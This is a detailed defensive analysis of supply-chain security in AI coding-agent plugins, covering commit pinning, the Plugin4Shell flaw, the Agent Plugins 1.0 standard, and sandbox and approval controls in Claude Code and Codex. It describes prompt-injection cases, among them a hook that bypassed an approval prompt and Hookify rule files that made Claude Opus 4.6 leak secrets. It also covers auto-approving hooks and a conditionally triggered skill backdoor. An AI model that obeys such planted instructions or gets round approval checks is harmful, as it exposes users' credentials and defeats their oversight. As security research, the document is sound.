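Authors can also delay a fix by accident. If deploy's manifest declares version 1.0.0 and its author fixes a bug without changing that number, Claude Code treats existing copies as up to date and skips the update. Anthropic describes this as pinning the plugin to its version string, but it's much weaker than a commit pin, because new users would get the corrected files while existing users kept the faulty ones, with both copies labelled 1.0.0. For plugins from git, an author can avoid this by leaving out the version, since Claude Code then uses the commit identifier instead.

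### Limits on an installed plugin

Claude Code does impose some limits on what a plugin can configure. An agent supplied by a plugin can't define hooks or MCP servers of its own, and can't set a permission mode, which determines how readily Claude Code runs tools without asking. Anthropic gives security as the reason. A plugin's default settings are limited too. Claude Code applies only two keys, one for the agent and one for a status line, and drops the rest, so deploy can't use its settings file to add a rule allowing `curl`. (A skill's `allowed-tools` field can grant pre-approval by another route, which a later section covers.)

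The ban on hooks and servers inside agents restricts less than it seems to, because a plugin can include both at its top level. As described earlier, top-level hooks and server processes start without a permission prompt and run outside the built-in sandbox. Monitors also run outside the sandbox, with the same trust as hooks. If the user disables a plugin mid-session, its monitors keep running until the session ends.

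A hook may undermine the permission prompts that remain. Red Hat cites a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor in which a malicious hook got past Claude Code's approval prompt, and the attack then used instructions hidden in text the model read to steal the user's files. Barring a plugin's agents from setting permission modes doesn't prevent this.

Calls to a plugin's MCP tools still go through session permissions. The user can configure these for each server, but only if they know the server exists. Anthropic notes that a project's `.mcp.json` doesn't list every server a session can load, because plugins can add their own.

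Claude Code has stricter rules for plugins committed to a project's `.claude/skills/` folder than for those installed from a marketplace. It loads such a plugin only after the user trusts that folder, asks for approval of each MCP server separately, and doesn't load the plugin's monitors at all. If deploy arrived this way, the user could accept the skill and refuse the server, which a marketplace install doesn't allow. The client can evidently ask about each server, so the single consent for marketplace plugins is a design choice and could change without a new package format.

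### Controls for organisations

Administrators can limit where plugins come from with the managed setting `strictKnownMarketplaces`, which users and projects can't override. If they leave it undefined, users can add any marketplace. An empty list blocks every marketplace, including Anthropic's official one, and a list of sources permits only those sources. Claude Code checks the rule before any network or file operation, and applies it when users add marketplaces and when they install or update plugins. If Acme's administrator allows only `acme/plugins`, Claude Code blocks an impostor marketplace at any other address, whatever its name.

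The rule applies to the marketplace, not to the individual plugins in it. Anthropic notes that users can still install plugins from an allowed marketplace even if those plugins run a local command, unless the administrator also sets `disableCommandPluginSources`. A third setting, `disableSideloadFlags`, blocks the command-line options that load a plugin for a single run without a marketplace. An organisation that wants to control exact versions can keep copies of approved plugins in its own marketplace repository and require a review of each change there.

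Enterprise organisations can also scan plugins. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes a check that runs when a member uploads or edits a third-party skill or plugin. The check usually takes one or two minutes, and it has been on by default for Enterprise organisations that hadn't chosen a setting before October 2, 2026. The result is a pass, a warning if Claude couldn't fully verify the contents, or a fail if it found malicious content.

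Only owners and people whose role lets them manage the organisation's libraries can override a fail. They may see an "Allow anyway" button, which Anthropic is introducing gradually. An override covers only one version, so the next release is scanned again. It also removes the banner for everyone with access to that version, so colleagues who open deploy later won't see a banner saying that it failed the scan.

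For the deploy plugin, the scan would cover the skill and the hook but not the MCP server, since Anthropic doesn't currently scan servers. It also skips plugins that were in the organisation before scanning began. Organisations that manage their own encryption keys, have a zero-data-retention arrangement or use a HIPAA configuration for health data get no scan, and these include some of the customers with the strictest security requirements. The scan runs when someone uploads or edits a plugin, so a developer who adds a public GitHub marketplace in the terminal would not trigger it.

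### How far Red Hat's criticism holds

Red Hat is right about code signing in all three cases. A commit pin shows that the client received the revision named in the catalogue, but it gives the user no independent evidence of who approved that revision.

Plugins in Claude Code's official and community marketplaces go through some central vetting. Other marketplaces have none, so any review is up to the marketplace's owner.

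Red Hat's claim about version pinning, that rerunning an install fetches whatever is on the default branch at that moment, is also too broad. It fits an unpinned git entry in an arbitrary marketplace, but Anthropic's documentation describes a commit pin for every community plugin. Whether it fits the official marketplace is less clear, because Anthropic makes no general promise to pin plugins there and warns in the README that they may change.

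The error affects Red Hat's advice that maintainers publish tagged releases, which is based on the claim that the marketplace can't pin plugins by content. A protected tag is better than a moving branch, but a marketplace entry can specify the full commit identifier, and maintainers who publish their own catalogue should use that.

Red Hat's statement that nothing runs in a sandbox is correct for hooks, monitors and local MCP servers from any marketplace. For `release.sh`, it is correct only under the default setting, because the optional sandbox can confine that script. Red Hat is also right that users consent only to the install.

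Red Hat's strongest example is Hookify, a plugin that had already been accepted into the official marketplace. Hookify read rule files from the user's project and passed their contents to the model through the hook system, which the model treats as trusted. Researchers at Pluto Security found that an attacker could plant such a file in a repository and steer the model of anyone who opened that repository with Hookify installed. They tested five malicious files, written to look like ordinary project conventions, on Claude Opus 4.6, and all five made the model leak environment variables and local secrets. A signature or commit pin would have confirmed that Hookify was unaltered but would not have stopped the attack, because the malicious text was in the project. Anthropic closed the report as working as designed, reasoning that a user who trusts a project folder also trusts the instructions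 inside it.

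## Commit pinning and the Plugin4Shell flaw

Marketplaces pin plugins because a review covers only the code that existed when someone read it. Red Hat compares installing an unpinned plugin to pointing a job in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, at an action's main branch. The job runs whatever code is on that branch, often with access to cloud secrets.

Attackers have exploited the gap between review and installation. In the campaign that reached 1.7 million installations in July 2026, they started with copies of existing skills and later added code that stole credentials, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. A review before that change might have found nothing wrong.

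### When a repository changes hands

An attacker can also take over a repository that people already install from, for example by stealing the maintainer's login. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, published on September 17, 2026, cites the startup's earlier research on such takeovers, called SkillJacking. It reports that repository takeovers hijacked 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents.

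In its disclosure, AIR Security reports 134,000 agents across 925 skills, an average of about 145 per skill, but doesn't explain how it counted them. An agent could mean an installation, a machine or a person, so a developer with the same skill on two laptops might count twice. The figures show that takeovers can affect many skills at once, but the total is not a reliable count of people at risk. The disclosure also doesn't say how many of the skills had a pin.

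Suppose a marketplace reviews the deploy plugin at commit `7c41e0...` and pins it there, and a stranger later gains control of the repository. The stranger can publish new code, but it gets a different identifier, so it won't reach users through the pinned entry as long as the client installs the pinned commit. New installs get the files that the marketplace reviewed, or fail if the stranger has deleted that commit.

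### The missing check

Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, requested the pinned commit from git and treated the lack of an error as confirmation that they had received it, without checking. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make that request return different code. The client would then install the attacker's version but report that it had installed the pinned commit.

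The pin protects the user only if the commit that ends up in the plugin's folder matches the one in the marketplace's entry. The clients tested whether the request for the pinned commit had succeeded, which doesn't guarantee that the two commits match.

AIR Security calls the flaw "zero-click" remote code execution, meaning that an attacker can run code on a victim's machine without the victim doing anything. The user has to choose a plugin to install it the first time, but automatic updates require no action. Sakis (2026) writes in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code and Codex both update plugins automatically by default. This is too broad for Claude Code, because automatic updates are off by default in its community marketplace, the one that pins every plugin. A zero-click attack on Claude Code required a pinned plugin with automatic updates enabled.

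GitHub's repository rules block the variant that affected Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, so for those three clients, only plugins hosted on Bitbucket or companies' own git servers were exposed. Gemini CLI had a slightly different flaw, which GitHub's rules don't stop. An attacker also needed control of the repository behind a plugin that the victim had installed or was about to install. The phrase "millions of agents affected" in AIR Security's headline therefore fits the number of people using the four clients better than the number an attacker could have reached.

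A marketplace could reduce the risk by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, but this would exclude other hosts that the clients officially support and wouldn't help Gemini CLI users. A full fix has to be made in the client, because the client turns the pin into files on disk.

### Four vendors, two fixes

AIR Security found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR Security's account with the vendors' pages on September 27.

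| Client | Fixed version | Dates | Public evidence |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Released June 16; Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR Security on June 17 | The release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | Released by August 5; AIR Security verified the fix on August 12 | The changelog lists "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
| GitHub Copilot | None confirmed | No fix found as of September 27 | No changelog entry about checking the installed commit |
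| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google confirmed on August 4 that it would not patch the client | Google has moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI |

(The August 5 date comes from *Codex CLI v0.146.1 Least-Privilege Runtime* (2026), which gives it as the release date of the next version.)

It is unclear whether Copilot still has the flaw. AIR Security reported no response from Microsoft, GitHub's owner, after June. In the press coverage that Sakis read, GitHub's only statement was that its platform blocks the attack. That is true of plugins on GitHub, but Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists two later releases on November 26 alone, and the summary of one mentions a fix to plugin configuration but not whether Copilot now checks the commit. This omission is weak evidence either way, since Anthropic fixed Claude Code without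 mentioning it in the release notes. Until GitHub confirms a fix, Copilot users should assume that a pin on a plugin outside GitHub may not hold.

Copilot's command-line client has supported commit pins since version 1.0.70-0, according to the release notes in *github github/copilot-cli v1.0.70-0*. Digital Matters notes that GitHub's documentation describes a pinned install as unaffected by later changes in the repository's branches. An administrator who relied on that description would have had no reason to look for this flaw.

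Nobody had reported an attack using Plugin4Shell by September 21, according to Sakis, who cites The Register. This is only mildly reassuring, because the client would still show the correct pin after a successful attack. The flaw also had no CVE number, the public identifier that many security tools use to find vulnerable software, so organisations that rely on those tools would have to check their client versions themselves. Digital Matters found no advisory from any of the four vendors. Updating the client protects later installs, but plugins fetched by an older version should be reinstalled so that they go through the new check.

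AIR Security has a commercial interest in the subject. It launched publicly two weeks before the disclosure, with $50 million in funding and a firewall that evaluates skills, plugins and MCP servers (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). In the disclosure, the company says that customers of its marketplace and filter were unaffected. OpenAI's changelog supports the central finding for Codex. For Claude Code, the public evidence for the fix is AIR Security's account of what Anthropic told it.

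### What a correct client compares

The repair takes one line, according to Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*: after fetching the code, the client looks up which commit it has and stops unless that commit matches the pin. For deploy, the logic would be:

```
pin    = the full commit identifier in the marketplace's entry
actual = the identifier of the commit now in the new folder

if actual differs from pin:
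    delete the new folder, keep the old version, report an error
```

The client has to take `pin` from the marketplace's catalogue and compute `actual` from the code it received. If it took both from the plugin's repository, whoever controlled the repository could make them match. It should also compare all 40 characters of the hashes, because two commits can share the first few.

The client has to make the comparison after the download and before anything in the folder can run. For the deploy plugin, it must do so before it starts the MCP server, registers the hook, or installs the plugin's JavaScript dependencies, since an attacker could have changed the dependency list too. An update needs the same check as a first install. If the client downloads the update into a separate folder, a failed check leaves the old version intact.

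A matching commit doesn't guarantee that every file in the folder belongs to it. If the client reuses an old folder, a script from the previous version might still be there, and NVIDIA's strict check exists partly to catch such leftover files. Installing into an empty folder avoids the problem. A client could also compare the files on disk with the commit's record each time a session starts, which would catch edits that another plugin or the agent made after installation. A check at installation can't detect those edits, though Plugin4Shell didn't involve any.

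If a marketplace entry has no pin, the client has nothing to compare the downloaded commit against. Before installing the plugin, it could at least show the user that the pin is missing, because pinned and unpinned plugins otherwise look the same.

### What a working pin leaves open

A pin identifies code but doesn't show that its author is trustworthy. In November 2026, AIR Security described a campaign it calls TrojanPony, in which attackers hid malware in imitations of popular coding skills and stole developers' credentials. The attack spread to other software projects and affected 487 GitHub repositories, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 in *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026). If a marketplace had pinned one of those imitations, a correctly working client would have delivered it to every user.

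A pin also does not guarantee that the commit was reviewed well, and even an honest review can miss problems. A skill that AIR Security planted as an experiment passed every scanner the company tried, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*.

The web pages that a skill cites are outside the pin, like deploy's npm server. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* that the security company Manifold Security found 349 skills citing placeholder domains that now lead to scams. A skill's author might have included such an address as a harmless example, but the pin still matches after someone else takes over the domain.

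### Pins and security updates

Pins block fixes as well as attacks. Suppose deploy's author discovers on Monday that `release.sh` can delete the wrong folder and publishes a fix that afternoon. The marketplace reviews it and moves the pin on Thursday. Someone who follows the main branch can get the fix on Monday, while users of the pinned version keep the bug until at least Thursday, or longer if they don't update.

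Suppose an attacker steals the author's login on Monday and publishes a malicious version, which the author notices and removes on Wednesday. Anyone who follows the main branch and updates in those two days gets the malicious version. The marketplace's reviewer, who starts on Thursday, never sees it. The delay protects users even if the reviewer isn't especially good at spotting malware, because it gives other people time to notice the attack.

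The better default is therefore for the marketplace to pin each plugin to a commit it has reviewed, and to update users automatically when it approves a newer one. Users remain exposed to known bugs while fixes await review, so the marketplace needs a faster route for urgent security fixes. Following the main branch makes sense mainly for someone who trusts the author, and the security of the author's account, more than the marketplace's review. Leaving a plugin at one commit indefinitely is hard to justify unless somebody is watching for known flaws in it. Pinning can also make those flaws harder to notice, because users who pin GitHub Actions by commit may lose the vulnerability alerts sent by Dependabot, GitHub's update tool.

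Removing a malicious plugin from a marketplace doesn't necessarily remove it from users' machines. After the security company Zenity reported the campaign of cloned skills, Vercel and GitHub took down the malicious skills and repositories within 12 hours, but people who had installed one had to delete it by hand, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. A marketplace can move its pin to a clean version, but this helps only users whose clients fetch the update. The marketplace also needs a way to disable installed copies through the client.

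The argument for delay is much weaker for the client itself. *Your Codex CLI Version Is a Security Boundary* (2026) reports that Backslash Security counted twelve security-relevant fixes in seven weeks of Codex releases. An organisation that froze Codex at the last of those releases, 0.141.0, would still have had the Plugin4Shell flaw, and its reviewed pins could have failed without warning. The same article describes how administrators can enforce a minimum Codex version across their machines. For Plugin4Shell, that minimum would be 0.146.0.

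## The Agent Plugins 1.0 standard

The Agent Plugins 1.0 standard defines one plugin layout that both Codex and Cursor can read. Previously, an author who wanted the deploy plugin to work in both clients had to maintain two packages with different layouts, although the skill and the server inside them were identical. The standard leaves signatures, provenance and permissions to each client. Codex 0.146.0, the release that fixed Plugin4Shell, also added support for manifests in the new shared format, according to the blog post *Agent Plugins 1.0*.

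### Maintainers and clients

Vercel made the original proposal and, according to its *Introducing Agent Plugins*, refined the format with AWS, GitHub, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor editor. They published version 1.0.0 on August 6, 2026. The steering committee started with one core maintainer each from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel, and Google announced the same day that it was joining. The seats belong to individuals, and the project's charter bars any company from controlling a majority of them, according to API Evangelist's *Agent Plugins*.

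Anthropic has no seat, although it created both skills and MCP, the two things that the standard packages.

Agent Plugins' *Compatible Clients* lists nine clients, all of which load both skills and MCP servers. VS Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro, and ChatGPT with Codex supported the format at launch. Hermes Agent, OpenClaw, Grok Bot, and NanoClaw joined the list later. Claude Code and Gemini CLI aren't on it. *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* (Hou, Wang and Blount, 2026) reports that Google already distributes some of its own skills and servers in the format and expects to support it in more products.

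### The deploy plugin in the shared layout

In the new format, deploy's folder could look like this:

```
deploy/
  plugin.json                         manifest
  skills/deploy/SKILL.md              instructions for the model
  skills/deploy/scripts/release.sh    script that uploads the site
  mcp.json                            one MCP server
  com.github.copilot/                 the hook, for Copilot only
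```

Skills and servers have fixed locations that the manifest can't change, so a reviewer knows where to find them. Hooks aren't portable in version 1.0, so the author has to put deploy's hook in a folder that belongs to one client. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) names `com.github.copilot/` as the folder for Copilot's hooks, custom agents, commands and rules. If deploy's hook is in that folder, someone who tests deploy only in Cursor would never see it run.

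Some publishers also keep the older packaging. Apache Magpie ships both an Agent Plugins manifest and client-specific ones. Upstash's *Agent Plugins Explained* says that client-specific versions of its Context7 plugin remain available for people who want features the shared format doesn't support, such as an always-on rule. Reviewers therefore have more files to read. Claude Code looks for servers in `.mcp.json`, while clients that follow the standard look in `mcp.json`, so the same folder could start a harmless server in Codex and a malicious one in Claude Code.

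### The ten manifest fields

The manifest, `plugin.json`, has ten permitted top-level fields, and only `$schema` and `name` are required.

| Field | Contents | What the client must check |
| :- | :- | :- |
| `$schema` | Identifier for a version of the standard | That it supports this version |
| `name` | The plugin's name | Length and permitted characters |
| `version`, `description`, `license` | Text about the release | That each is text |
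| `homepage`, `repository` | Web addresses | That each is text, even if it isn't a valid address |
| `author` | Name, email and web address | That it holds only these three, as text |
| `keywords` | Search terms | That it is a list of text |
| `extensions` | Data for particular clients | Only the entries that the client implements |

None of these fields holds a signature, a digest or a request for permissions. The `author` and `repository` fields come closest to recording identity and provenance, but they contain whatever the plugin's author typed. An attacker could enter NVIDIA's name and the address of its repository, and the manifest would still be valid.

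A digest works better in a marketplace's catalogue, outside the package it describes, and a signature can go in its own file. Sabic (2026) notes in *The Complete Guide to Agent Plugins* that a skill's folder may contain any additional files, so an NVIDIA skill packaged as a plugin could keep its `skill.oms.sig` and a user could still verify the skill. The standard doesn't require any client to verify it.

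The lack of a permission request is more serious, because the author knows best which permissions the plugin needs and the manifest is the obvious place to declare them.

### What happens to a "permissions" field

Suppose deploy's author wants to declare that the plugin needs only one network address and one folder, and adds a field for this:

```
{
  "$schema": "(identifier for version 1.0.0)",
  "name": "deploy",
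  "permissions": {
    "network": ["upload.example"],
    "read": ["site/"]
  }
}
```

The manifest violates the schema because `permissions` isn't one of the ten fields the schema allows. The Agent Plugins specification requires a client to report the unknown field, ignore it, and continue loading the plugin if everything else is valid. It also forbids clients from giving unknown fields any meaning, so a client that enforced the author's limits in `permissions` would violate the standard. Deploy's server therefore starts with the same access it would have without the field.

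Both the plugin's author and a user who reads the manifest before installing may believe that the limits apply. They could learn otherwise from the client's report, but the specification doesn't define who has to see it, so a client could write it to a log that nobody reads.

The `author` object accepts only its three fields, so if deploy's author added a public key there, the client would have to reject the whole plugin. The specification allows unknown fields only at the top level, where an author would probably put a list of permissions.

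### Extension namespaces

A client's maker can define its own permission data under `extensions`. The entry's name is a domain in reverse order, normally one that the maker controls, which prevents clashes without a central registry. For a client whose maker owns example.com, the author could write:

```
"extensions": {
  "com.example.client": {
    "permissions": {
      "network": ["upload.example"],
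      "read": ["site/"]
    }
  }
}
```

That client could show the list to the user, refuse the plugin if the list was malformed, and enforce the list with a sandbox. The standard allows this because each client decides what its own namespace means and how to handle errors in it. A client that doesn't implement the namespace must ignore the entry without checking its contents. Cursor, for example, would load the same plugin without these limits.

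Ignoring an unfamiliar namespace is safe when it contains hooks, because the client then runs less of the plugin's code. When it contains limits, ignoring it gives the plugin more access than its author asked for. To restrict deploy in every client, its author would need to write a separate entry for each one, or the clients would have to agree on one namespace and implement it the same way.

### What the path rules protect

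The standard does require every package file that a client discovers, reads or executes to be inside the plugin's folder after the client follows any symbolic links. If `references/notes.md` in the deploy skill is a link to the user's private SSH key, the client must refuse to open it, which keeps the key out of the model's context. If `mcp.json` gives a server's program as `../bin/server`, which is outside the folder, the client must skip that server but still load the plugin's other parts.

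According to the specification, these rules "do not sandbox a plugin subprocess". A server at `./bin/server` satisfies them but can still open the same SSH key directly once it is running. The rules also don't apply to a server's arguments, which the client passes on without interpreting them as paths.

The `command` field has a similar weakness. It must name a single program rather than contain a line of shell code, so that clients don't have to parse shell code. But a plugin author can name the shell itself, `sh`, and put the code in its arguments.

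The standard also gives each local server a data folder, which the client must preserve when it updates the plugin. The specification suggests keeping installed dependencies there. If a malicious release of the deploy plugin saved an altered library in that folder, the library would remain after an update to a clean release, and the clean server might load it. Neither a signature nor a commit pin would reveal the altered library. Uninstalling deploy might not remove it either, because the standard makes deleting the data folder optional.

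### Code from outside the package

Deploy's server entry shows how a valid package can depend on code that isn't in it:

```
"status": {
  "type": "stdio",
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["@example/deploy-server"]
}
```

The `stdio` type means the client starts the server as a program on the user's machine. In this entry, that program is `npx`, which the user already has, and the npm package is only an argument. The entry contains no path to check, so it passes the path rules even though the server's code comes from npm. The specification uses `npx` in one of its own sample entries.

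The standard lets the author name an exact version or bundle the server's code, but requires neither. It also defines no dependency list that a client could check before starting the server.

An entry can instead point to a remote server, whose code is not on the user's machine. Clients must use HTTPS for any server that isn't local, and must not forward the headers configured in the plugin to a different site without the user's explicit authorisation. These rules protect the connection, but the server's operator can change its behaviour at any time.

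### Why the maintainers kept the format small

Kirschner (2026), in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, writes for the steering committee that permissions, approval flows, sandboxing, publisher identity, provenance and signatures remain the responsibility of clients. Version 1.0 includes skills and MCP servers because both already had open specifications and wide adoption. It leaves out hooks and commands because clients disagree on how they work and how to secure them. Vercel adds that a small format is easier to implement.

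Hou and colleagues defend the omission of permissions in particular. They argue that an editor, a command-line tool and a managed company platform have different obligations to their users, so one set of rules wouldn't suit all of them.

This is a good reason not to standardise approval prompts or sandboxes. Claude Code's rule `Bash(npm run *)`, for instance, has no obvious meaning in a client without a tool called Bash. But it is a weaker reason to omit a simple list of the folders and network addresses a plugin needs, because clients could display the list the same way even if they enforced it differently. The maintainers already took this approach with MCP servers. The standard defines one configuration format for them, and each client translates it into its own.

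### Whether portability spreads bad plugins

*Agent Plugins 1.0* argues that the standard makes attacks portable as well as plugins. A poisoned plugin that used to install in one client can now install in six, and each client or user has to detect it separately. The post cites ElasticBack, research from August 2026 in which a backdoor hidden in a single skill document acted only under certain conditions.

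The standard probably adds less risk than the jump from one client to six suggests. Skills already worked across clients, and the July campaign had reached 1.7 million installations before the standard came out. An attacker who wanted to target several clients could also easily write a few extra manifests. The bigger change is that server configurations are now packaged with the skills, and a local server can run code without any action by the model.

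A shared format can also help defenders. If a publisher ships identical files to every client, one review and one list of digests can cover them all. This no longer works once a tool adapts the package, because the original digests won't match any file the tool changed. *Round-Tripping an Agent Plugin with WIQD* (Levert, 2026) describes an early Microsoft tool that imports an Agent Plugin, adapts it for Microsoft 365 Copilot and exports it again.

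Clients that follow the standard can also treat the same package very differently. Forkast, citing VS Code's documentation, reports that the editor implicitly trusts a plugin once it is installed. Nous Research says that its Hermes Agent keeps portable plugins disabled until the user enables them. The standard gives marketplaces no way to learn that another marketplace has removed a plugin because it contained malware.

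### Prospects for signing and permissions

The project keeps a public list of topics a later version might address. API Evangelist reports that the list includes signatures, provenance and dependency resolution, and Hou and colleagues report that it also includes permissions and sandboxing. Neither account mentions a draft design for any of them.

Proposals start in the project's public discussions on GitHub. Kirschner writes that a new feature needs a concrete use across clients and evidence that client developers will implement it the same way. Even a complete technical proposal for signatures would therefore need several clients ready to check them.

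If a later version of the standard added a permissions field, older clients would handle it more safely than they handle an unknown field or namespace today. Each plugin declares which version of the standard it targets, and a client must reject a plugin whose version it doesn't support. An older client would therefore refuse a plugin that uses the new field instead of running it without its limits. An attacker could avoid the field by continuing to target 1.0.0, so clients would also need a default limit for plugins that declare no permissions.

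## Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Gemini CLI

In Claude Code, the deploy plugin's hook runs at the first session start after installation. Codex installs the same plugin but doesn't run its hook until the user reviews that hook, and OpenAI doesn't allow plugins with hooks in its public directory. The clients differ less in how they limit a running plugin. In Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Gemini CLI, most limits apply to the whole session, so the deploy plugin usually has the same access as the agent.

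### Two routes into Codex

Codex and ChatGPT share one public plugin directory. Before listing a plugin, a publisher must verify a personal or business identity with OpenAI, and the directory displays the verified name. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the publisher then uploads a ZIP file, automated checks scan its metadata and skills, and an OpenAI review team decides whether to approve the plugin. If the plugin connects to an MCP server, the publisher must also prove control of the server's domain and supply a video, five test cases the plugin should handle, and three it should decline.

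The test cases mainly show whether the plugin works, since a malicious publisher could choose tests that never trigger the plugin's harmful behavior. The identity check is more useful against impostors, because a plugin's manifest can name anyone as its author.

OpenAI would reject the deploy plugin as it stands. It doesn't accept packages with hooks, and it expects a server at a public HTTPS address rather than a program that `npx` starts on the user's machine. (A separate process exists for desktop-only plugins with local servers.) The author would have to remove the hook and host the server, and nothing in the package would then run before the user's first request.

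Some listings carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge, which OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes as the result of a review for quality, reliability and usefulness, conducted with selected developers. The review criteria it lists don't include safety, and OpenAI warns that the badge doesn't replace an organisation's own security review. Before installing a plugin, users can see its description, skills, connected apps and setup requirements.

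Developers can bypass OpenAI's public directory by adding a marketplace, for example with `codex plugin marketplace add acme/plugins`. OpenAI doesn't review plugins outside its directory, so the marketplace's owner, here Acme, decides what to check. The catalogue entries described in OpenAI's *Package your plugin* can pin a plugin to a Git commit, and Codex has enforced these pins since it fixed the Plugin4Shell flaw. The entries have no field for a signature or a file digest.

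An entry can also point to an npm package. Codex downloads the package without running its install scripts, which is safer than Claude Code's approach. But the version is optional and may be a range. OpenAI's sample entry uses `^1.2.0`, which accepts any later release below 2.0.0, so two people who install from the same entry a week apart may get different code.

### Updates in Codex

For a plugin in the public directory, any change to a skill requires a new ZIP file with its own checks and review. Changes to a hosted MCP server don't require a new package. OpenAI scans the server every day, and eligible changes go live once they pass the automated checks, without another decision by the publisher. A new tool stays unavailable until it is approved. If the scan flags a change to an existing tool, Codex keeps using the description OpenAI approved earlier.

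Holding back a description protects the text that the model reads but doesn't stop changes to the server's code, which runs on the operator's machine. Suppose deploy's author moved the status server to a public address and later sold the domain. The buyer could start recording every request without changing the tool's name or description, so OpenAI's scan might not detect it.

For other marketplaces, the user can run an upgrade command, and Sakis reports that Codex also updates plugins automatically by default. OpenAI notes that refreshing a marketplace can install or replace files even for a disabled plugin. Disabling the deploy plugin therefore stops Codex from using it but doesn't preserve the old copy for inspection.

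### Hook review

Codex computes a digest of each hook's definition when the user trusts the hook. If the definition later changes, the digest no longer matches and Codex skips the hook until the user reviews it again. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex also prints a warning at startup when hooks are waiting for review, and the `/hooks` command shows each hook's source.

Codex would therefore skip deploy's hook if someone replaced `git fetch` with a command that copies SSH keys. But many hooks only name a script, as OpenAI's sample does with `session_start.py`. According to Datadog Security Labs, Codex's review covers the hook's definition but not the contents of the files it refers to. An update could therefore rewrite the script without invalidating the user's earlier approval. Plugin authors can avoid the problem for short hooks by putting the whole command in the definition.

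Users should also check which event a hook responds to. A `PermissionRequest` hook runs when Codex is about to ask for approval, and it can approve the request itself. Codex then proceeds without showing the prompt, unless another hook denies the request. Trusting such a hook therefore lets it approve some later requests on the user's behalf, though the review screen presents it like any other hook.

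The documented flag `--dangerously-bypass-hook-trust` skips the review and is meant for automated jobs whose hooks have already been checked elsewhere. Hooks that an administrator supplies also skip the review.

### Codex's sandbox and approvals

According to OpenAI's *Plugins*, a plugin's skills are available as soon as it is installed, and installing it doesn't change the user's approval settings. The session's sandbox mode limits what the skills' commands can reach, and its approval policy determines when Codex has to ask for approval.

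OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives Codex's defaults as of June 2026. Commands have no network access and can write only to the workspace (the current folder and temporary directories). Codex makes `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` read-only inside the workspace, so a script can't plant a git hook or change the project's Codex settings. For folders without version control, Codex recommends read-only mode. Claude Code's built-in sandbox, by comparison, is off until the user enables it.

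With these defaults, `release.sh` could build the site without a prompt, but Codex would ask before letting it upload. The user expects that request because uploading is the plugin's purpose. If the script also sends the project's passwords to another address, that approval covers both transfers.

Codex can limit network access to a list of permitted addresses, but the list is part of `network_proxy`, a feature that is off by default and doesn't grant network access by itself. If a user who is tired of prompts sets only `network_access = true`, every command in the session has unrestricted outbound access. If the user also turns on the proxy and permits only `upload.example`, the upload would work and the theft would fail. The list applies to the whole session, so other plugins could reach `upload.example` too.

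OpenAI defines the sandbox mode as a limit on commands that the model generates. Codex starts deploy's hook and local server from configuration files, so they fall outside that definition. The agent's calls to the server's tools are subject to the approval settings, and Codex always prompts for approval before calling a tool described as destructive. The server's author writes that description, so a tool that deletes a website wouldn't trigger the rule if the author didn't describe it as destructive.

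*Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired Codex's stricter `untrusted` policy in version 0.149.0 on August 20, 2026. Under that policy, Codex asked before every command that could change anything, even inside the sandbox. The nearest replacement is probably read-only mode with approvals on request, in which Codex has to ask before it edits a file or runs a command.

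Users can also send approval requests to a second model. It checks for signs of data theft, attempts to find credentials, and destructive actions, and it must deny anything it rates as a critical risk. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. The second model reviews only requests that would have needed approval anyway, so it never examines commands that stay inside the sandbox.

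### The part of Codex that does apply to one plugin

Vaughan points out in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* that trusted and untrusted plugins in the same Codex session share one sandbox. Users can't give a deploy plugin network access while denying it to a code formatter unless they run the two in separate sessions.

MCP tools are the exception. A user who installed deploy from Acme's marketplace could add this to their Codex settings:

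```
[plugins."deploy@acme-tools".mcp_servers.status]
enabled = true
default_tools_approval_mode = "prompt"
enabled_tools = ["check_site"]
```

Codex would then offer the model only the `check_site` tool and ask before each call, whatever the settings for other plugins' servers. The rule survives updates because it is in the user's file, not the package. If Acme later added a second tool, the model couldn't call it.

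| Limit in Codex | What it applies to | Effect on deploy |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Sandbox mode | The session | Confines `release.sh` when the agent runs it |
| Approval policy | The session | Makes Codex ask before the upload |
| Permitted domains | The session | Restricts where `release.sh` can connect, if the user has set up the proxy |
| Hook trust | One hook definition | Stops the hook until the user accepts it |
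| MCP tool policy | One server in one plugin | Restricts calls to `check_site`, but not the server process |

### What Codex administrators can enforce

Codex administrators can set requirements that users can't override. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* includes rules for permitted sandbox modes and approval policies, and a `deny_read` list for files such as the keys in `~/.ssh`. The list is useful because the defaults restrict reading less tightly than writing and network access. The `allow_managed_hooks_only` setting makes Codex skip all plugin hooks.

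An allowlist for MCP servers matches each server's name and identity. In OpenAI's example, a local server's identity is the command that starts it. Deploy's command is `npx`, which can launch any package on npm, so an entry for it would identify the launcher but not restrict the package. An administrator could tighten the rule by requiring plugins to bundle their servers as named programs.

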